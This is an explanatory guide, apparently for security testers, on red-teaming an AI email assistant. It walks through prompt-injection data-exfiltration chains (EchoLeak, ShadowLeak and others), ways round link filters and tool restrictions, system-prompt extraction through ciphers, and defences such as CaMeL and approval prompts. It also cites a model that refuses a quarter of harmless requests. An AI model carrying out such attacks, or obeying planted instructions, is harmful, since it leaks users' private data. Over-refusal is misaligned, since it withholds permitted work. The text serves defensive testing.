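The best-documented attack on a product like the mailbox assistant is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Copilot could read an employee's email, files and chats but could not send mail, so the attackers had to find another way to get data out.

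*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim Labs, describes the attack chain. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each stage to the standard security control that should have stopped it.

| Stage | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | An outsider's email passed Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, because it read like a request to a person | A guardrail |
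| Retrieval | When the employee asked a question, Copilot put the email in the same context window as internal documents | Access control |
| Answer | The model picked out sensitive information and wrote it into a web address | The model |
| Link removal | Software that removed outside links from answers missed a less common way of writing them | An output filter |
| Image loading | The address belonged to an image, which the browser tried to fetch without a click | Nothing, since browsers normally do this |
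| Permitted sites | The browser could load images only from listed sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request | A network restriction |

Only the first and third stages depended on deceiving an AI model. A tester who supplied Copilot's answers directly could have found the incomplete link filter and the permissive Teams service without writing a prompt injection. This would still have taken skill. Aim Labs first tried a SharePoint service that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and found the Teams service after more searching.

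The stub would not have shown how easily the email got past the filter, or how often Copilot would retrieve it. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing a long email covering many office topics. The tester could check retrieval by sending a harmless email from outside the organization and seeing whether Copilot used it when answering questions about internal matters.

People disagreed about how serious and how new the flaw was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Nobody is known to have used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral say that earlier prompt injections were largely theoretical, but Willison lists 14 earlier cases, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, in which researchers showed that data could be stolen from real products.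 Ravia makes the narrower claim that no earlier attack on a major AI product had worked without the victim doing anything specific.

Similar failures have continued in other products. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 attack on a Salesforce agent. Salesforce's list of permitted image sites included an expired domain, which the researchers registered and used to receive customers' data. In May 2026 he reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opens such a message, its images load from an attacker's site, so sending it is less safe than it seems. A tester with a stub could have found either flaw by supplying one answer or one email.

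The tester also has to monitor the systems that data could leave from. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might not have recorded the leak.

### Which powers an agent may combine

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The mailbox assistant meets all three. He says vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking external communication, which tends to reduce usefulness the least. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing requests but is not meant to stop planted instructions from influencing answers.

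Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it would include an assistant that could delete the employee's mail but could not send data out. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

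Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the mailbox assistant. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, remove B by running the agent without real data, or restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message.

The tester can check each of these. If the assistant reads only colleagues' mail, the tester can have a colleague forward a stranger's message and see whether the stranger's text gets through. If it writes only to trusted recipients, the tester can supply calls that copy an outside address or write to an internal mailing list with outside members. A new session does not separate the properties if saved memories carry the stranger's text into it.

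Restrictions written in ordinary code can also have gaps. Willison had praised a restriction in Claude that let its web-fetching tool visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 he described how Ayush Paul got around it. The tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site whose links let the model spell out the user's name one letter at a time. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

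### Six designs and what they leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent around one principle. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the software should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
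| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
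| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, and another reads that text without tools | Corrupt whatever the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of query, but not how the model presents the result |

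Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send today's calendar to a manager. If the plan is fixed in advance, an instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add an email to a stranger, but it can still change the message the manager receives, perhaps by inserting a false request to approve a payment.

The recipient isn't always safe either. If the employee asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the software must work out their addresses from the mailbox, where a stranger's messages might affect the result. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to an email and calendar assistant, they warn that planted text could still influence recipients and message bodies. The tester therefore needs to find out whether the value of each argument in each tool call came from the employee or from something the assistant read.

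### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, combines the dual-model and code designs and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. If the mailbox assistant used CaMeL, a request to answer a supplier's question about prices would go roughly like this.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's message, looks up the price, drafts a reply and sends it.
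2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the supplier's message under a name that the program can use, but the planning model never reads the message.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and the price list and drafts the reply.
4. Before sending the draft, the software checks its sources against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending text based on a confidential document to anyone who may not read that document.

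An instruction hidden in the supplier's message can influence the draft but cannot add a step to the program. Without the security policy, the instruction could still put a confidential figure into an email that the program would send anyway. The tester can supply a malicious draft for the third step and check whether the policy stops it from being sent.

The design restricts the agent as well as the attacker, because the planner has to choose every step before it receives any results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to matter little for most requests to an email assistant. But if the employee asks the assistant to do what a colleague's email requests, the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

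Researchers often measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness by counting the tasks the agent still completes on the benchmark in *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 70 tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss on this benchmark as comparatively modest. They tested their own extended version with five models and found that the loss was generally smaller with more capable models. Filters can cause a larger loss. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test in which an injection detector cut the share of tasks that an agent completed under attack from 61 to 32 per cent. Completion rates under attack can be too low, because some of AgentDojo's planted texts replace information the agent needs. For example, if the attack has overwritten a bill, the agent can't pay it even if it resists the planted instruction.

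Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents protected by CaMeL could be unsafe when they worked together. They built a system in which a coordinating agent received information from a database agent and passed it to a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the summary to an outside address. The first two agents treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator pasted its summary into a request written in plain English, and the messaging agent treated the entire request as its user's instructions, so it sent the summary to both the colleague and the outside address.

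On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. The extended version of CaMeL, which passes untrusted data between agents separately from instructions, reduced the rate to zero. The 0.2 per cent is a good result for CaMeL, but it also shows that a benchmark can understate a real weakness, because the researchers had already demonstrated the gap between agents by hand. The tests ran without security policies, so they measured whether an attacker could change the agents' steps, not whether data could leak through steps the user had requested.

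### Harm through permitted actions

An assistant that answers suppliers has to read their messages, look up prices and send replies. A developer can't remove any of these powers without breaking the feature. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. The mail server can check that the assistant is able to send mail as the employee, but not whether the employee wanted a particular message sent.

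Restricting an agent's environment still leaves some failures to test for. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the agent can send email, planted text can still make it leak data in a plausible message. The agent could also quote a customer the wrong price or leave a deadline out of a summary without breaking any rule the software enforces.

Developers can write rules to prevent some of these harms. Software can compare any price in an outgoing email with the price list, or limit how many messages the assistant sends in an hour. The tester can then try to send a wrong price or exceed the message limit to see whether the software blocks it. No such check will catch a summary that is accurate but misleading.

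If the tester assumes that the model can output anything, almost every permission can produce a finding. For example, any assistant that can email customers could send insults to all of them. The tester needs to rank these findings by how much damage each would do and who could cause it, or the owner will receive a list of everything the product can do.

### People who approve everything

When an agent needs all three of Meta's properties, the usual remedy is for it to ask the user for approval before it acts. If the model can be manipulated, this works only when the user reads the request and can recognise a bad one.

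Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

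The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline over a session.

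Users examined larger decisions more closely, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The mailbox assistant might therefore do better to ask the employee once about everything it intends to send than to interrupt them ten times.

A tester can count how many approval requests an employee gets in a normal day and check what each one shows. If the screen shows only a message's subject line, the employee can't tell that the message contains a stolen contract. Even a careful employee may miss data that the assistant has encoded in invisible characters, a trick Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The tester can use the stub to supply such a message, with dummy data, and see whether the approval screen reveals the hidden text.

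The automated check uses a classifier, so a strict tester would not treat its judgement as a fixed rule. In tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12 per cent of deliberately difficult attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Willison accepts that it works better than constant approval requests, but doubts it could catch a routine-looking install command that fetches a malicious package. He prefers restrictions that do not depend on an AI system's judgement.

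### What attacks on the real model still add

A stub gives the same results whichever model the product uses, but the choice of model can greatly change the risk. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 planted-instruction scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each, on several coding agents. On each product's most permissive setting, the attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 per cent on average against Anthropic's latest models. With Anthropic's automated check switched on, none succeeded against its three models.

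Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks on an older Claude model, so the results don't show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who adapted to them. But if two products have the same permissions and one model follows strangers' instructions far more often, the owner needs to know, especially where the software can't stop a harmful action.

Attacks on the real model can also reveal outputs that the tester would not have thought to supply. A model may combine two tools in an unexpected order, or omit any mention of an email that influenced its answer. Such attacks also show whether a harmful sequence is practical. The stub can search for a contract, choose the right file and mail it without a mistake, while a manipulated model might pick the wrong document or stop to ask the employee a question.

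A demonstration can also settle a dispute with a developer, who may dismiss a finding that only assumes the model can be manipulated. It is harder to dismiss a test in which a dummy contract arrived at an outside address.

If time is short, the tester can begin with the stub and use the results to decide where to attack the model. For example, the software might block all outgoing mail except replies to people who have already written to the employee. The tester can then drop every scenario in which the assistant sends a contract to a new address, and spend the time on getting it to put confidential information in a reply to the attacker's email.

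## Can a flaw in an AI product be fixed and retested?

When a tester reports that the mailbox assistant will send a contract to a stranger, the owner expects the developer to fix the flaw and the tester to confirm the fix. In a conventional test, the developer changes the code, and the tester replays the exploit and closes the finding if the exploit no longer works.

Some flaws in AI products can be fixed and retested. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing service that Microsoft's testers attacked with a malicious file. The service's developers then updated an outdated component and moved it to an isolated environment, where it could not reach the network. A tester could check the update by uploading the same file, and check the isolation by trying to reach an internal address from inside the environment. The isolation would also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws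 in the component.

Fixes to conventional software sometimes fail, for example when a developer blocks only the exact text the tester typed and leaves the underlying mistake. But another developer can read the new code and work out which other inputs it will block. Nobody can yet read a model's weights this way, so a retest proves much more about a change to the surrounding software than about a change to the model's behaviour.

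### Six repairs and what a retest can show

| Repair | In the mailbox assistant | What a retest can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | Take away the tool that sends mail | Whether any call from the model can still send mail |
| Narrow a permission | Allow mail only to colleagues | Whether the software refuses each kind of outside address |
| Require confirmation | Ask the employee before sending | Whether the software waits and shows the whole message |
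| Add a filter | Screen incoming email with a classifier | How often the tested attacks get through, and how much honest mail the filter blocks |
| Reword the system prompt | Add a warning about instructions in email | How often the tested attacks succeed with this version of the model |
| Retrain the model | Reward it for ignoring planted instructions | How often the tested attacks succeed, including kinds left out of the training |

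If the developer removes the mail tool or restricts its recipients, the tester can check the fix by replacing the model with a stub that makes the forbidden calls directly. The results apply however an attacker words the email, because the wording doesn't affect the check. The test doesn't cover other ways data could leave the product, such as a shared file.

A restriction is less certain if a model can loosen it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, which enforces an agent's permissions outside the main model but uses a language model to update them as the agent works. An attacker can try to persuade this second model that a harmful action is necessary for the task. Progent's developers report that such attacks succeeded only about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time, but a fixed rule would not be exposed to them at all.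 A tester therefore needs to check what can change a permission as well as whether the software enforces it.

With a confirmation step, the tester can verify that the software sends only what the employee approved. The tester needs a separate test with people to find out whether employees would refuse a bad message. In Anthropic's experiment, most participants approved the dangerous command.

A filter, a new system prompt or further training changes how often attacks succeed, so a retest has to measure their success rate. It also has to include attacks adapted to the fix. Nasr and colleagues recall that developers once added a short line to the prompt to switch web browsing off, and attackers soon learned to add a line that switched it back on.

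Retrained models, like filters, can be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, along with PIGuard and MELON. All three had low failure rates against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50 per cent of 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

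### How long should a retest last?

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how long different defences lasted. They put three secrets, such as a database code, into the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model attacked the chatbot, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to improve the next ten. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret revealed and less for other parts of the prompt. The attack ended when a reply scored at least 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

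| Defence | Round of the first score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Stated levels of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Hard-coded filter on replies | None in 500 rounds |

Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round. A retest of 50 messages would have ended after round 5, and its low scores would have been of little use in predicting the later jump.

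The filter's perfect result shows that attackers could not write a prompt that stopped a fixed rule from blocking the listed strings, but it does not show that the secrets were safe. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program searched for the same text. If the chatbot had disclosed a secret in encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the program would have recorded no leak.

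Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing-tool vendor Swept AI, conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the defences except the filter on replies, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and no reply scored more than 0.1, which is less than the score for one secret. Combining several imperfect repairs may therefore be worthwhile, even though a tester can't show that they will keep working.

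### A repair that stopped only the original attack

In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak private data from the user's mailbox. Radware (2025) says it reported this flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI on 18 June and received notice of a fix on 3 September. On 26 September it reported a variant, later named ZombieAgent, that used the same method in a different form. Radware (2026) says it found the new flaw in the guardrails against prompt injection.

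According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the variant on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* gives the same sequence but relies on Radware's account. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from showing that vendors' fixes are inadequate. Still, OpenAI's second fix strongly suggests that the first did not stop the variant.

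The researchers reported the variant 23 days after the notice of the first fix, and OpenAI then took 81 days to fix it. Anyone who replayed the original email in September would have seen the attack fail, and might have closed the finding while data could still leave by much the same method. To test the repair properly, a tester would have had to check whether private data could leave in any request the agent could make.

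### Recording a flaw that nobody can remove

Closing a finding after the first repair can look like a mistake if a variant of the attack then succeeds, but a finding kept open until nobody can manipulate the model may stay open for as long as the product exists. Sinha and colleagues propose a way to avoid this problem, based on two catalogues that security engineers already use.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a particular product. DigiCert (2025) describes CVE-2024-3721, which lets an attacker run commands on two models of video recorder made by TBK Vision. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that lead to such flaws. CWE-918, the weakness in Microsoft's video service, is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf. A vendor can fix the flaw in a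 CVE entry with a patch, but the patch won't remove the same kind of mistake from other software.

Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of an attack in that class as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. For the mailbox assistant, the class would be prompt injection, and one vulnerability would be that a stranger's email can make the assistant mail a document to an outside address. If the developer restricts recipients to colleagues and the restriction works, the tester can close that vulnerability. If somebody later gets a document out through a calendar invitation, the tester records it as a separate vulnerability in the same class.

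EchoLeak has a CVE number, so the industry already records some prompt injections individually. Deciding where one vulnerability ends and another begins is difficult. Ten differently worded emails that misuse the same tool probably belong in one entry, because a single restriction would stop them all. But if the fix is further training, nobody can predict which of the ten it will stop. A weakness in one hosted model may also affect thousands of products, with different consequences depending on the tools each product has.

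Sinha and colleagues add that testers may need to wait longer before publishing such flaws and coordinate with more companies. Open-weight models are especially difficult because their developers can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

#### Are unpatchable flaws new?

Security teams have managed the processor flaw Spectre and the insecure Border Gateway Protocol for years without being able to remove either problem. Sinha and colleagues compare AI flaws to these two cases, and the comparison supports their advice to manage AI flaws the same way.

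It is a weaker guide to how exposed a product is. An attacker who uses Spectre generally has to get code running on the victim's processor, and one who tampers with internet routes needs control of a network's routing equipment. An attacker who targets the mailbox assistant only has to send an email. Email fraud is just as easy to attempt, but an employee who receives a fraudulent email doesn't usually search the company's documents and send them out within seconds.

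The routing protocol is also hard to fix because too many networks depend on it for anyone to replace it. Sinha and colleagues think AI developers still have a rare chance to settle on secure designs before insecure ones become entrenched. David C worries that companies are already on course to build generative AI into most applications. If he is right, prompt injection could become hard to remove for the same two reasons.

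### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

When no single repair is enough, a developer can keep attacking and repairing the model. Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of small language models it released in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes this process as a cycle with five stages.

1. The developers collected examples of safe and unsafe answers, including new ones that addressed the red team's findings.
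2. They trained the model on these examples along with ordinary ones.
3. They ran automated safety tests and chose the best versions.
4. Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently of the training team, tried to get harmful content from those versions.
5. The developers used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what to work on next.

The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. One simply asked for harmful content, and the other used public jailbreaks, encoded text and conversations that escalated gradually. Both tried single prompts and longer conversations.

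After several rounds, the models produced 75 per cent less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the cycle fixed much of what the testers had found. But the same team's findings had guided the training, so the test was similar to replaying old exploits, and the figure may overstate the protection against new ones. When the red team tested a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, it resisted common jailbreaks in four languages, but role-playing over several turns still produced sexual content, violent content and hate speech in all four.

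Repairs can also make a product less useful. On a public test called XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful requests but also 26.4 per cent of the harmless ones. A retest of the mailbox assistant should therefore include ordinary work, such as replying to a supplier, to check that the assistant can still do its job.

The Phi-3 results concern harmful content from a model on its own, not planted instructions in a product with tools. They are therefore better evidence for the general method than for how well it would work against prompt injection.

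### Will prompt injection go the way of the buffer overflow?

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team took part in the Phi-3 work, hope that enough rounds of repair will make an attack cost more than it is worth. They predict that prompt injection will eventually resemble the buffer overflow, which still occurs but is now "largely mitigated through defense-in-depth measures and secure-first design".

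David C doubts that history will repeat itself, because defences against buffer overflows enforce a distinction between data and instructions that language models lack. He gives the example of ARM processors that tag areas of memory and enforce the tags.

The two sides agree that some attacks will always succeed and that ordinary software should limit the damage. They disagree about how rare successful attacks can become without fixing the underlying cause. The strongest models have become much harder to manipulate since January 2025, which supports the forecast Bullwinkel and colleagues made that month. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which tested recent models against automated attackers, concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

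Making an attack take longer helps only if the extra work deters the attacker. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, placing security rules at both ends of the prompt delayed a severe leak from round 49 to round 277. Sending 2,770 messages by hand would exhaust most people, but a program can do it easily. The forecast therefore seems more likely to come true for products with tightly limited permissions than for those that rely on the model to resist attacks.

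### Ten successes before the repair and none after

Suppose a planted email made the mailbox assistant send a dummy contract in 10 of 50 attempts. The developer adds a warning to the system prompt, and the same email then fails in all 50 attempts. The table shows how likely 50 failures would be at different values of the attack's true success rate.

| True success rate after the repair | Chance of no successes in 50 attempts |
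|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |

The email originally worked about 20 per cent of the time, so the improvement is almost certainly not luck. But by the usual rule for a run of failures, the email could still work up to about 6 per cent of the time.

The tester also has to check that the warning caused the improvement. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), an automated attacker needed only 50 queries to find a text that always got past the best single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini. In later measurements the attack no longer worked. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change to the model, a change in which servers handled the requests, or the mix of test conditions. A developer who had reworded the system prompt in the meantime might have credited the new wording. The tester can avoid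 this mistake by alternating between the old and new versions of the assistant on the same day.

The 50 failures provide almost no evidence about other emails. After the original attack had stopped working on GPT-4.1-mini, the model still generated a deletion call in 41.4 per cent of trials with a more varied set of prompts. The tester should read the new warning and write attacks to get around it, then try other techniques, other places to plant the text and other tools that could leak the contract. Keeping some of these attacks from the developer helps, because the developer might otherwise adjust the warning until it stops only those attacks. The same applies to retraining, since a larger collection of attacks did not reliably produce a better defence in the PIPETTE experiments.

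When the supplier next updates the model, the tester has to run the original email and its variants again, because the warning may affect the new version differently. Until then, the report can say that the email failed in 50 attempts and give the date and model version, which is more accurate than calling the flaw fixed. If the developer had instead made the mail server reject outside addresses, the tester would only need to confirm after the update that the rule was still in place.

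## Is a leaked system prompt a security finding?

Testers of a product like the mailbox assistant often begin by trying to make it recite its system prompt. If this works, the owner may have nothing to repair, even though the text looks impressive in a report because the developer plainly did not mean users to read it.

### Why a model gives up its instructions

A system prompt describes the product's job, tone, tools and rules, and it may also contain a password, the address of an internal server or a note about a particular customer. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the edition renames "System Prompt Leakage" as "Hidden Context Exposure". The category now includes tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else in the context window that the user can't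 see.

The model has to read the system prompt to follow it, so it can quote, summarise or translate the prompt, just as it can with an email. A web server, by contrast, can run its source code without sending it to the browser.

A developer can tell the model to keep the prompt secret, but that only adds another instruction for an attacker to override. In 2024 Microsoft Copilot's system prompt told it to refuse to discuss its instructions, but Copilot revealed the prompt when someone asked for it in a simple cipher. Willison links to the leaked text in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*.

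*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, was an early systematic study of the problem and first appeared in 2023. The researchers tried simple written requests on 11 models, using prompts from three sources, and found that the requests revealed the prompts with high probability. Those models are now old, but rules against revealing secrets in the prompt also failed in the 2026 experiment by Deep and colleagues.

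### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its system prompt may make one up. An invented prompt can look convincing because most system prompts begin similarly. The model may also reproduce another product's prompt from its training data, since several collections of leaked prompts are public.

If the owner is helping with the test, the tester can compare the extracted text with the original. The owner can also put a random ten-digit number in a test copy of the prompt. A model that made up its answer would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number.

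A tester without the owner's help can ask for the prompt in several ways, each in a new session, and compare the answers. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used agreement between answers to estimate whether an extraction was genuine. If the mailbox assistant gives the same unusual rule in English, in Polish and in a cipher, it is probably copying the rule from somewhere. Agreement on "You are a helpful assistant" is weak evidence, because a model could easily generate that sentence every time without copying it.

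The tester can then check whether the product's behavior matches the extracted prompt. If the prompt limits summaries to six sentences, the tester can ask for a summary of a very long email. If it names a tool, the tester can see whether a request for that tool has any effect. These checks can confirm individual lines but not the whole text, and the model may have left something out.

### The case against reporting it

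OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the previous edition of the list, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it to enforce security. The developer's mistake is to store a password in the prompt, or to rely on the model to enforce permissions set out there. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a product's rules without seeing the prompt, by sending requests and watching the results.

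The 2026 edition takes the same position. According to SC Media's summary, developers should assume someone could discover the hidden context, keep credentials out of it, and never rely on it alone to enforce access.

Web testers already treat a page's source code this way. Any visitor can read the scripts a website sends to the browser, and a tester wouldn't normally report that as a flaw. They would report a password in one of the scripts, or a shop that let the browser calculate a price and accepted the result without checking it.

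Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so users can read them without an attack. A widely used product can therefore work without a secret prompt. Other companies may not be able to publish theirs safely, because their prompts may contain sensitive information that Anthropic's do not.

An attacker may not need the system prompt. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows the type of product but not the exact wording of its system prompt. They class extracting a confidential prompt as a prompt injection that breaks only the application's rules. If the developer never told the model to keep the prompt confidential, a user who gets it by asking has not broken those rules.

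### How a leak can help an attacker

A leaked system prompt can help an attacker choose an attack, even if it contains no passwords. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt names the type of database behind a tool, so the attacker knows which kind of SQL injection to try. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who learns only the names of a product's tools and the information each one takes. The attacker can then write a planted instruction that names the right tool and gives its inputs in the right form.

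Some of the usual examples of harm from a leaked system prompt are weaker than they look. OWASP describes a bank chatbot whose prompt says that customers may transfer no more than $5,000 a day, and suggests that knowing this lets an attacker get around the limit. But a customer who knows the limit can exceed it only if the bank's software fails to enforce it, and could also discover the limit by trying to transfer $5,001.

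A 2026 attack on Copilot is better evidence that disclosure can help attackers. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that researchers at the security firm Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot about itself, and its answers helped them work out how to steal data. Their attack, CoSnitch, used malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has since fixed the problem on its own servers. Copilot revealed information about its guardrails rather than the text of its system prompt, so keeping the prompt secret might not have prevented the attack.

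Invicti says the 2026 edition of OWASP's list treats exposure as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity from informational to critical. Exposure is critical when it can lead to an attacker running code or stealing a large amount of data.

These accounts don't measure how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. A tester could measure this by running the same automated attacker against the mailbox assistant twice, once with the system prompt and once without it, with the same number of attempts each time. If the attacker succeeds in 12 of 100 scenarios without the prompt and 30 with it, the leak clearly matters for that product. If the figures are 12 and 13, the developer has more important problems to fix.

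### The dispute over Microsoft Copilot

In January 2026, a disagreement between Microsoft and the security engineer John Russell over four flaws he had reported in Copilot became public. The security company TecnetOne says these included direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt. Russell also got around a ban on certain file types by encoding a file as plain text, and ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases and, according to the security blog HackingPassion, said they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

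Microsoft's reasons, according to TecnetOne, were that the behaviour did not cross a defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised access to data or extra privileges. Some observers defended the decision by arguing that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, and that the fault therefore lay in Microsoft's product rather than in language models generally.

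Russell's comparison is a good answer to the claim that nobody could prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour harmed anyone. A flaw that is hard to prevent can still be harmful. EchoLeak depended on the same weakness in language models, and Microsoft fixed it because a stranger could steal an employee's data.

Microsoft's reasons are stronger, at least for a prompt that contains nothing sensitive. HackingPassion says Russell's reports came a week before Microsoft patched Reprompt, an attack in which one click on a link let an attacker keep questioning the victim's Copilot, even after the victim closed it. It could reveal the victim's location, recent files and past conversations. Reprompt gave an attacker access to another person's data, whereas a user who reads Copilot's system prompt in their own session gets no access to anyone else's account from the wording alone.

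Microsoft's AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes attacks that aim to leak "(part of) the system/meta prompt". This blanket exclusion saves the company from paying for thousands of reports of the same harmless text. But someone who rejects reports by category might overlook one in which the leaked prompt contains a working password.

A separate Microsoft guide is more flexible, rating the severity of an attack on a model's inputs by how confidential those inputs are. It likewise rates theft of a model as critical if the model is confidential and low if it is already public. By the same principle, the severity of a system prompt leak would depend more on what the prompt contains than on the fact that it leaked.

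Bounty rules also have a different purpose from a penetration test. They set out what a company will pay strangers to report, while in a penetration test the owner and tester can agree during planning on what matters to the owner. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify and report. An owner who wants the prompt kept confidential should therefore say so before the test begins.

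### Three prompts for the mailbox assistant

The three prompts below would give a tester equally good screenshots but call for different reports.

| What the prompt contains | What to report | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write briefly and politely | At most, a note that users can read the prompt | None needed |
| A working access key for the document search | The key is in the prompt | Replace the key and store the new one outside the context window |
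| The only rules on who may read which documents | The document search does not check access rights | Make the search enforce the rules |

An attacker who reads the tone instructions in the first prompt learns that the assistant writes briefly and politely, which anyone who has received one of its emails could guess. The owner could publish the prompt without making an attack easier. If the tester rated the leak as a serious flaw, the developer might spend a week adding secrecy instructions and filters that protect nothing sensitive.

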